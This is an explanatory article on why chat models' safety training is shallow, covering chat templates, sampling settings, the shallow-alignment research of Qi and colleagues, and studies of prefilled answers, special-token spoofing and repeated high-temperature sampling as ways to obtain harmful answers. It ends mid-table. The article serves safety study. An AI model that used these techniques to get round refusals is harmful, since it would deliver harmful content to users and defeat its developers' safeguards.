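# How decoding settings and special tokens weaken safety training in language models

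## How a chat model turns a request into an answer

Chat models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar services, are language models that answer written messages. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety training or safety alignment. People have sometimes overcome these refusals with invented scenarios and long arguments, but refusals can also fail when the wording of the request stays the same and something around it changes. The change can be to the settings that control how the model samples its words, the opening words of the answer, or a control symbol in the prompt that normally marks where a text ends. These small changes often have a large effect, which would be unexpected if safety training made harmful content improbable throughout an answer. Researchers therefore treat them as evidence about how deeply the training reaches. Interpreting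 that evidence requires some knowledge of how a model turns a request into an answer.

### From messages to tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands or more, and each token has its own number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates which token comes next. Developers first train it to do this on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, more select set of conversations. The central point of Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the widely used Transformers software library, is that all such models, chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens, and that a conversation is one such sequence.

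The guide illustrates the steps with a harmless example. A developer writes two messages for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. One has the role "system", which is for standing instructions, and asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate. The other has the role "user" and asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A chat template, the fixed format that turns a conversation into a single sequence, then combines the messages. It writes a marker for the system role, the instruction and an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, then a marker for the user role, the question and another EOS token. The sequence ends with a marker for the assistant role. The tokenizer, a separate piece of software, converts the sequence into token numbers, and the model continues it. The model writes a few lines of pirate talk explaining that humans can't eat any helicopters because they are flying machines.

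Hugging Face warns that without the marker at the end, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The markers also differ between models, even between two that developers fine-tuned from the same base. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which shares a base with Zephyr, uses a pair of instruction markers around each user message and has no marker for the assistant. Either model performs drastically worse with the other's format. So a model learns to answer as an assistant together with a particular layout of tokens.

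Most tokens stand for text, but special tokens, including the EOS token, are reserved vocabulary entries that mark structure, such as the start or end of a message. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), modern chat templates follow the rule that only the template can insert a special token. If a user types out the token's name, the tokenizer splits it into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives a different input. This is like typing the words "new line" instead of pressing the return key.

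Developers adopted this rule for security, because without it anyone could type a message that contained the markers for a second, invented message. Edelman and colleagues compare the danger to SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody enters database commands into a web form, and they note that OpenAI knew of the problem when it created ChatGPT. The rule stops users from typing real special tokens, but plain-text imitations can still fool current models. Only the software around the model enforces the rule, so a person who runs the model on their own machine can put the number of a special token anywhere in the sequence.

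### From scores to the next token

For each position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. With uᵢ for the logit of token i and t for a number called the temperature, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At t = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature sharpens them in favour of the leading token, and a higher one flattens them. A made-up vocabulary of four tokens, with logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, shows the size of the effect.

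| Temperature | Token A (logit 4) | Token B (logit 2) | Token C (logit 1) | Token D (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 11.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 57.9% | 21.3% | 12.9% | 7.8% |

The model's logits are the same in all three rows. Only the last step, which turns them into a choice, has changed.

Decoding is the procedure that makes this choice. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here token A, and sampling approaches it as the temperature falls towards zero. The other common methods draw at random after discarding part of the list:

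- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities so that they again sum to one, and draws from those. With k = 2 and a temperature of 1, token A has a chance of 88.1% and token B 11.9%.
- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, and rescales in the same way. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1 the set is A and B. At a temperature of 2 those two reach only 79.2%, so token C comes in as well.

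Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to address dull or incoherent prose. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Beam search, which looks for the continuation with the highest overall probability, produced text that repeated itself. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish, which they traced to what they call the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together turn up fairly often.

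A fixed k is a crude way to cut off unlikely tokens because the number of suitable words varies. A small k gives bland text where hundreds of words would do equally well, while a large k lets in unsuitable tokens where only one or two words fit. Rescaling then makes those unsuitable tokens more likely than they were before. Top-p sampling keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated on a few of them and more when it is spread out, reportedly ranging from one token to about a thousand. People who change these settings usually want better or more varied writing, and the settings come from research on that problem, which did not consider refusals.

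Once decoding has picked a token, the software adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The loop continues until the model produces an EOS token, or in many chat models an end-of-turn token, or reaches a length limit, which was 128 new tokens in the helicopter example. The same loop also produces the reasoning that many recent models write before their answer.

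The loop never goes back to change a token, so an unlikely one stays in the sequence and affects the rest of the answer. The formula also doesn't take into account where a token came from. If someone else writes the first five words of the answer into the sequence, the model calculates the probabilities for the sixth exactly as if it had sampled those five words itself.

### Where refusals come from

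Nothing in the loop checks whether an answer is harmful. Refusals come from the same probabilities as any other answer, and developers train the model further to produce them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual recipe as a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which are refusals when the request is harmful. Preference training uses judgements about which answers are better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score that stands in for human preference, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler variant, direct preference optimization, trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

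Both kinds of training change the model's parameters, which changes the logits. After a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal become very probable, while tokens that begin a compliant answer become improbable, though seldom impossible. Qi and colleagues argue that this shift mostly stops after the first few tokens of the answer, a condition they call shallow safety alignment.

A company can also use a second model to screen the chat model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers its customers this option and lets them choose whether to only score the text or block it. Such a filter does not depend on the chat model's logits, so a test of a commercial service may measure the filter as much as the safety training.

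### Who controls which step

A person's access to the model determines which of these steps they can interfere with. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, controls every step. They can leave out the chat template, put special tokens in odd places, read every logit, set any temperature, and write the start of the answer themselves.

A customer who reaches a model through an API, a company's interface for other people's software, has less. The customer sends a list of messages with roles, and the company's servers apply the template and run the loop. Some decoding settings may be open. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists:

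- a temperature from 0 to 2 and a top-p threshold;
- a bias between −100 and 100 that the customer can add to the logit of a chosen token, where the extremes should in effect ban the token or force it;
- the log probabilities of up to 20 of the likeliest tokens at each position;
- up to four strings at which generation stops;
- up to 128 separate answers to one request.

Not every model supports every option, and the newest ones support fewer. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers moving to that family, developers cannot set temperature or top-p or get log probabilities in a request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning, so these options are unavailable on both. Some smaller models in the family can still run with reasoning off.

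Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has also restricted these settings. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any temperature, top-p or top-k value other than the default. Anthropic's interface also long allowed prefilling, in which the customer writes the first words of the answer. According to *Create*, Anthropic's reference page for sending messages to Claude, if the last message in the list has the assistant role, the answer continues directly from the end of that message. Prefilling has ordinary uses, such as holding a model to a data format or making it pick one letter in a multiple-choice question. But Anthropic now describes prefilling as available only on models that support it, and according to its *Claude Platform release notes* for 7 October 2026, code that relies on prefilling or on the sampling settings can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

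A person using a chat app or website generally controls only the text of their messages, though they can ask again for a different answer. They cannot use an attack that needs a high temperature or a prefilled answer, even if it works well on open-weight models in a laboratory. Similarly, many published results on older commercial models relied on access that customers of the newest models no longer have.

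### Counting successes

Researchers who test these manipulations mostly report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get an answer judged harmful when the attack is used. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. Qi and colleagues, for instance, use 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. They use "attack success rate" only for tests under attack and call the same share without an attack the "harmfulness rate".

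Without an attack, the base version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, while the safety-trained chat version gave none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%. By this measure, safety training works very well as long as the template, the decoding settings and the start of the answer are the ones the developers intended.

Because sampling is random, the number of tries also matters. Suppose that a given request has a probability p of drawing a harmful answer each time somebody sends it (this p has nothing to do with the threshold in top-p sampling). The chance that all of n independent tries end in harmless answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

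1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 9.6% in ten tries and 72% in 128 tries, the number of answers that OpenAI's interface can return to a single request. A model that looks safe when a tester asks each question once may therefore look much less safe when someone asks the same question many times.

The formula applies only to independent tries at a single request. Tries are not independent under greedy decoding, where the same prompt should give the same answer every time, so repeating it gains nothing. An attack success rate is also an average over many requests, so it may not be the probability for any one of them. Suppose a test reports a rate of 1%. If every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, about 72% of them will succeed within 128 tries. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, the rate after 128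 tries is still 1%.

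## Why safety training acts mainly on the first words of an answer

Qi and colleagues proposed the idea of shallow safety alignment in 2024 to explain why several very different attacks worked on the same models. Prefilled answers, unusual sampling settings, optimised strings of text added to a request and a few steps of further fine-tuning all make the usual opening words of a refusal less likely, or skip them. Qi and colleagues argue that this is often enough to get a harmful answer, because safety training has changed little beyond those words. They credit other groups with similar observations and connect their own to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model a style of answering and adds little to what it already knows.

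### How a model can look safe

Let x be a harmful request and h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on the tokens of a harmful answer. The product rule for the probability of a text gives

P(h₁ h₂ h₃ … | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ h₃ … | x, h₁)

The product is small if either term is small. In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, training lowers the probability of h₁ to zero but leaves the probability of the rest of the answer, given h₁, at one. The model then never writes this answer by itself, but it would always complete it if someone else supplied h₁.

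A made-up example shows the same thing with less extreme numbers. Suppose every answer opens with either a refusal or compliance, and those that open with a refusal are always harmless.

| | Base model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a compliant opening | 90% | 1% |
| Chance that a compliant opening leads to a harmful answer | 95% | 93% |
| Chance of a harmful answer overall | 85.5% | 0.9% |

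Safety training almost eliminates harmful answers to requests sent in the normal way, but when someone writes a compliant opening into the answer, the rate of harmful answers falls only from 95% to 93%. By contrast, in what Qi and colleagues call deep safety alignment, the model still tends to return to a refusal after many harmful tokens.

### What a refusal opening does to a base model

Refusals begin in much the same way each time, as this explanation requires. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the safety-trained version of Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

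Qi and colleagues then tested how much of a model's safety such an opening could account for. They wrote a refusal opening into the start of each of the base models' answers and let the model continue. These are the shares of harmful answers for three of the five openings they tried:

| Opening written into the answer | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
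| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest refusal opening, the Gemma base model gave fewer harmful answers than its safety-trained version gave without any opening supplied (2.1%). This is because people who apologise and decline in ordinary text seldom go on to do what they declined, and a base model learns this pattern from its original training data. Developers could therefore get most of the safety they measure by making a few opening tokens more probable.

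The experiment shows that this shortcut exists, but not that safety training uses it. The shortcut is also imperfect. After "I apologize" alone, both base models still gave a harmful answer about one time in seven. Since the judge tested for harm, a vague or irrelevant continuation would count as safe even if it was not a refusal.

### Comparing the two models token by token

To find out whether training takes the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base at every position in an answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

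KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Here P(i) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token i as the next token, Q(i) is the probability that the base model gives it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and large when the safety-trained model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. In the invented example, if we treat each choice as a single token, the divergence is 2.22 at the start of the answer and 0.004 just after a compliant opening.

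To compare both models on the same text, Qi and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its refusals removed write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. For position k, they gave both models the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, then compared their predictions for the next token. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a harmful answer has begun, the safety-trained model predicts the next words much as the base model does. This is consistent with the models' behaviour, as the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% when the researchers supplied more of the harmful text.

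Qi and colleagues describe the result as training spending most of its KL "budget" on the first tokens, which is a little loose. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that the divergence between two models over whole texts is the expected sum of the per-token divergences, taken over texts written by the first model in the formula. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) derives the same result for both orders of the two models, with the texts coming from a different model in each. In the experiment, a third model wrote the texts, and the safety-trained models would hardly ever produce them. The values on the curve therefore don't add up to the total change that training made. They do show how the model behaves once harmful text is already there, which is what matters for a prefilled answer.

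A KL curve also measures only the size of a difference, so it would rise just as much if training had changed a model's punctuation. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, examines which tokens a base model favours more than its chat-trained relative does. Most were formatting, such as the end-of-turn token, brackets and line breaks, and few had anything to do with harm. For harmful requests, the number of tokens the base model favoured fell from about 45 in the first three positions of the answer to about 35 after the fifteenth. It also fell for ordinary requests, from about 30 to 25, so some of the decline probably comes from chat training in general. The comparison also pairs a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 chat model, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with fine-tuning.

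### Why training gives little signal after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues explain the pattern by what the model encounters in training. People who write example refusals for supervised fine-tuning will refuse from the first word, because it would be strange to write half of a harmful answer and then decline to continue. The examples therefore don't cover what to do after a harmful opening.

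Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. Early in training, some of these begin by complying with harmful requests, and their low scores make such openings rarer. In the invented example, only about 10 in 1,000 answers from the safety-trained model begin this way, so training has few chances to correct what follows. It would have none if the model always began with a refusal. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the base model, but they compute it on the same answers, so it also has little effect on what follows a compliant opening.

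Direct preference optimization differs because its training pairs can include a harmful answer as the worse one, so the model does process harmful text. But the objective depends on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The model can therefore make the whole answer very unlikely by making its opening very unlikely.

The training data may add to the effect. A different group, Qi, Qiu and colleagues, truncated preference datasets at various points in *Shallow Preference Signals* and trained models on what was left. They report that the signal distinguishing the preferred answer from the rejected one is often in the early tokens. Their finding concerns preference data in general, so the tendency may not be specific to refusals.

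#### Later tokens that the model already predicts

Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to prove, in different ways, that ordinary training must be shallow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a base model can already finish a refusal once the refusal has begun. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, and training raises that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. If the model is nearly certain of the rest of the refusal, it learns almost nothing from the later tokens.

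The theorem covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. It assumes that beyond some position the base model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, for a small ε. If the learning rate is also small enough for the number of training steps, the trained model's predictions at late positions stay close to the base model's.

Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, where the gradient on that token's logit is still half its maximum. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, because much of the remaining probability goes to other wordings with the same meaning, and they claim only a "soft" version of the assumption. The measurement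 supports the tendency they describe, but it doesn't show that the training signal nearly vanishes, as the theorem requires.

It suggests another reason for caution about KL curves. If the text so far makes the next token easier to predict, two models' predictions have less room to differ, however the models were trained.

#### Later tokens that no longer affect the harm

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, asks instead how much a token can still change the outcome. Suppose that every complete answer has a fixed harm score. At any point in an answer there is then an expected harm hₜ, the average score over all the ways in which the model might finish. Young shows that position t contributes the following to the gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters:

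E[ Cov( hₜ , ∇ ln P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The covariance measures whether the tokens that training could make more likely also raise or lower the expected harm. If the first k tokens determine how harmful the answer will be, hₜ no longer depends on the next token at any position after k, so the covariance at those positions is exactly zero. Young calls this k the harm horizon.

When the horizon is less sharp, Young uses harm information, the average squared change in expected harm when the model adds a token. If the pressure to avoid harm is weak, the KL divergence at each position after training is at most proportional to the harm information there. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the usual objective, so more data or better optimisation would not remove it unless the objective also changed.

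In the invented example, this formula gives the base model harm information of 0.081 at the opening and 0.043 at the next choice, about half as much. For the safety-trained model, the values are 0.0086 and 0.0007, a ratio of about thirteen to one. In this example, the choice after a compliant opening at first provides a reasonable training signal, which fades as training makes such openings rare. This agrees with what Qi and colleagues say about reinforcement learning.

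The proof may not fully apply to real models. Its treatment of the finished model assumes in effect that training can adjust each position separately, but a language model uses the same parameters at every position. Training on openings could therefore also change later behaviour, for better or worse. Young also points out that the horizon may differ from prompt to prompt, and that a zero gradient shows where training applies no pressure, not that the model is unsafe there. A base model might break off a harmful answer even without safety training, although the high harmful rates of the Llama-2 and Gemma base models make this unlikely for them.

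Bach and colleagues give the more general reason that early tokens affect more of the loss because they are part of the context for all later ones. This would apply to any fine-tuning, and it fits the decline they found on ordinary requests.

Fine-tuning that undoes safety training also acts mainly on the first tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest at the first tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. Six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

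### Whether a refusal holds once it has begun

The term "shallow" suggests that the remedy is to carry refusals some number of tokens further. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, try to work out how far. They treat the model as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Some states are refusals, and each training step makes the model more likely to stay in them. The effect of a step shrinks by a factor γ each time. For the chance of leaving a refusal to fall below δ, their theorem requires more than

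log(δ(1 − γ)) / log γ − 1

steps. In their worked example the model at first leaves the refusal state 30% of the time, and with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01 the answer is 65 steps.

This number is hard to connect with real training. Applying the update rule literally in the same example gives a "probability" above 1.4 of staying in the refusal state, so Kao and colleagues have to rescale the values in their experiments. They also assume for convenience that a refusal is absorbing, meaning that a model can't produce harmful content once it has begun to refuse. But the base models in the refusal-opening experiment produced harmful content about one time in seven after "I apologize".

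Safety-trained models can also switch from a refusal to a harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage partway through an answer could turn it harmful, even after many tokens of refusal. This worked in more than 75% of tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, a newer model from Google. The opening therefore does not always determine the rest of the answer. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth does not fully describe the problem, and that models tend to continue whatever the most recent text has started. This tendency would also explain why a refusal opening works so well on a base model.

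### Newer models and models that reason

The original experiments used models of about seven billion parameters from 2023 and early 2024. Repeating the KL comparison requires full access to the probabilities of both the safety-trained model and its base, so outsiders can do it only for open-weight models whose developers release both versions. The direct evidence therefore comes from small models, and it's uncertain how well it applies to the largest commercial ones.

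The pattern has carried over to newer small open models. In a Llama-3.1-8B model, Bach and colleagues measured a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 towards the twentieth token, a clear decline but still some way from zero. Prefilled harmful openings also worked on all four models they tested, and newer models of this size were not more resistant. Success rates ranged from 23% on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 96% on Qwen-3-8B, a later model from Alibaba.

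By October 2026 some researchers were treating shallowness as established and building on it. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B write a short assessment of the user's intent and a one-word decision before each reply. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe in every case, even before any further training. This resembles the refusal-opening experiment, except that the forced text was a label before the reply rather than an apology at its start.

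Ma and colleagues then trained the models to make better decisions. A per-token KL analysis showed that the training mainly affected the assessment and decision, and affected the reply less. This is roughly what we would expect from Young's argument, since in one version of the method the reward depended almost entirely on the decision. It also means that in a model that reasons before it answers, the influential tokens may be somewhere in the reasoning rather than in the first words a user reads.

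There is less evidence on whether reasoning helps a model recover once harmful text is in place. Bach and colleagues tested Qwen-3-8B on 384 harmful requests, with harmful openings already written into the answers. In 145 of its answers the model explicitly discussed whether the request was safe, but 136 of those answers were still harmful, usually because the discussion came after the harmful content. A reasoning model normally reasons before it starts its answer, so this test provides little evidence about how such a model would handle a request in ordinary use.

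## Temperature, top-k and top-p: how sampling settings change refusals

If safety training works mainly by making a refusal the most likely opening to a response, then a model's safety depends partly on how the software samples that opening. Changing the temperature, top-k or top-p raises or lowers the chance of an unlikely opening.

### One opening under different settings

Suppose a model has just received a harmful request, and the first token of its reply has the invented probabilities in the first row of this table. The last column treats the rest of the vocabulary as a single token.

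| Setting | Main refusal | Second refusal | Compliant opening | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 95.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Temperature 2 | 72.7% | 12.9% | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Temperature 1, top-k 3 | 95.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.9 | 76.7% | 13.6% | 9.6% | 0% |

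Dividing the logits by a temperature t raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/t. At a temperature of 1, the main refusal is about 63 times as likely as the compliant opening. At 2, it is about 8 times as likely (the square root of 63), and at 0.5, about 4,000 times (63 squared).

Top-k depends only on rank, which temperature never changes. The compliant opening ranks third, so a k of 3 keeps it and a k of 2 removes it. Top-p depends on the probabilities, which temperature does change. At a temperature of 1, the main refusal alone exceeds the threshold of 0.9, so the software discards everything else. At a temperature of 2, the two refusals together reach only 85.6%, so the software also keeps the compliant opening if it applies the temperature first. A threshold of 0.99 would keep that opening even at a temperature of 1.

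Repeated sampling makes these differences much larger. In 50 independent draws, the probability of getting the compliant opening at least once is 1% at a temperature of 0.5, 53% at 1 and 99% at 2.

A compliant opening doesn't always lead to a harmful answer, though. If 93% of such openings do, as in the invented model of the previous section, 50 draws at a temperature of 2 will almost always include at least one harmful answer. If the model recovered after nine compliant openings in ten, the chance would be 37%. These figures are simplified, because the temperature also applies to every later token. A refusal can turn into something else after a few words, and a compliant answer can turn into gibberish.

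Real models also have more than one way to refuse. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took requests that the small open model Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding and sampled new answers at a temperature of 2. Within the first four tokens, 43% of the answers differed from the usual opening, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal phrase. But about 93% of answers on the same benchmark were still refusals. Most of the answers that began differently therefore refused in other words, which would be unexpected if, strictly, only the first few tokens mattered.

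### Forty-nine chances to fail

In 2023 another group published an exploit that only varies these settings, and Qi and colleagues reran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They generated one answer to each harmful request at each of 49 settings: 20 temperatures from 0.05 to 1, nine values of top-k from 1 to 500, and 20 values of top-p from 0.05 to 1. A scoring model picked the most unsafe answer to each request, and only that answer counted towards the attack success rate. They left the system prompt blank, as in the original exploit.

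The rate was 54.9% on HEx-PHI and 84.3% on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests from the paper that introduced the exploit. Qi and colleagues had measured at most 1.5% on HEx-PHI at their usual settings, a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the model dates from 2023 and further training on recovering from harmful openings sharply lowered the exploit's success on both sets.

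The exploit's 49 settings gave the model 49 chances to fail, where an ordinary test gives it one, so a successful attack doesn't necessarily show that any particular setting disables refusals. The settings also never flattened the model's own probabilities, because no temperature exceeded 1. Many of them sharpened those probabilities, and a top-k of 1 is greedy decoding.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They tested the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat on the MaliciousInstruct requests, drew 49 answers at every setting instead of one, and also tried temperatures of 1.5 and 2. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The chance that at least one of 49 answers was harmful rose with temperature, k and p. This partly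 contradicts the exploit's original paper, which presented certain settings as making a model more vulnerable on a single try.

How can the average stay flat while the other number climbs? Take ten invented requests:

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful answer, two of the requests | 100% each | 80% each |
| Chance of a harmful answer, the other eight | 0% each | 5% each |
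| Average for a single answer | 20% | 20% |
| Expected share of requests with a harmful answer in 49 tries | 20% | 94% |

At the low temperature, repeating a request does not make a harmful answer more likely. At the high temperature, each of the eight resistant requests has a small chance of getting one, and a 5% chance per try becomes a 92% chance of at least one harmful answer in 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same kind of shift. As the temperature rose, the chance of a harmful answer fell for many requests, but more of the requests that had practically no chance came to have a slight one.

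Repeating a request can be nearly as effective as using a much more elaborate attack. One test took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and tried each 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged a successful jailbreak. The best of the 17 methods had scored about 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. The 83% overstates the danger because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, many of the supposedly harmful requests are harmless, such as one for advice on using adult dating apps.

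*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in an experiment with unaltered harmful requests. A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B was harmful 16% of the time with greedy decoding and 12% at a temperature of 1. Over 1,000 draws, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer was 61% at a temperature of 0.7 and 71% at 1. For Gemma 3 1B, the single-answer rate fell from 8% with greedy decoding to 7% at a temperature of 1, while the rate over 1,000 draws rose from 45% at 0.7 to 51% at 1. Two other Llama models never exceeded 13% at any temperature or number of draws.

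Studies that measure only averages tend to find little effect from sampling settings. *Code Red!* (2025) used an automated search over temperature, top-k, top-p and a repetition penalty to make ten models respond as harmfully as possible to harmful programming requests. The search made no large difference, though it ran for only ten steps per model, which is short for four settings. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) calls Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct "markedly temperature-fragile" because its attack success rate rose from 87.4% under greedy decoding to 90.1% at a temperature of 1, but this change is modest, and the model was already failing most of the time.

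*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) found that attacks on seven models needed more queries on average when the temperature was lowered from 1 towards 0.3, or the top-p threshold from 0.95 towards 0.5. A setting that barely changes the average refusal rate can therefore still matter a good deal to someone who keeps asking.

### How often the same request gets a different decision

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) looked at individual requests instead of averages. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. There was no jailbreak or system prompt. Every request was run at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with top-k and top-p off and five random seeds at each temperature. A seed is the number that starts the random draw, so a new seed normally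 gives a new answer. Each model gave 20 answers per request, for a total of 70,080 across the four models.

For the comparison across models, Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The stability index of a request is the share of its answers that carry the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

If a model refuses a request in 18 of 20 answers and partly complies in the other two, the index is 0.9. A request that always gets the same label scores 1. Across all 20 answers, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model.

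Larsen also computed the index at each temperature separately, using only the five seeds. The mean over the four models fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. The drop looks small because the index stayed at 1 for most requests. The share of requests whose label changed at least once rose from 7.8% to 19.4%. It rose much more for Llama (5.1% to 23.6%) than for Qwen 3 (12.0% to 18.4%).

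Less consistent refusals don't necessarily mean more harmful answers. According to Larsen, full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers, perhaps because less coherent answers don't engage with the request. Many of the changes were between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of requests with a change across all 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Copyright was by far the least stable subject, with a stability index of 0.568 for 112 requests, while requests about self-harm scored 0.990. Much of the instability therefore involves requests where people might also disagree about the right response.

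Some of this variation does not come from sampling. Even under greedy decoding, Llama produced five identical answers for only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding in the graphics processors, which can vary with how the software groups requests and can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy answers to 154 requests, but the judge still labelled the answers to nine of them inconsistently. The 7.8% at temperature 0 is therefore partly measurement error.

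The study used only five seeds, too few to detect rare failures, and no person checked the labels. Larsen calculates that an attacker would need a median of only two queries to get full compliance, but the figure covers only the 454 of 3,504 request-model pairs in which full compliance had already occurred. It therefore leaves out requests for which harmful answers are possible but rare.

The results still show a problem for tests that ask each question once. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the majority label of the five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both numbers are slightly inflated because the answer is itself one of the five. Readers often can't correct for the effect of temperature, because most jailbreak papers neither fix nor report it, according to *The Great Pretender* (2026).

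### Newer models and higher temperatures

Howard and colleagues provide the most recent measurements, on seven open models including Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4 family. They began with 2,650 requests, about half of which a model should refuse. For each model, they kept the requests it refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each at three temperatures. The table shows the share of those requests that received at least one coherent, non-refusing answer out of the ten.

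| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
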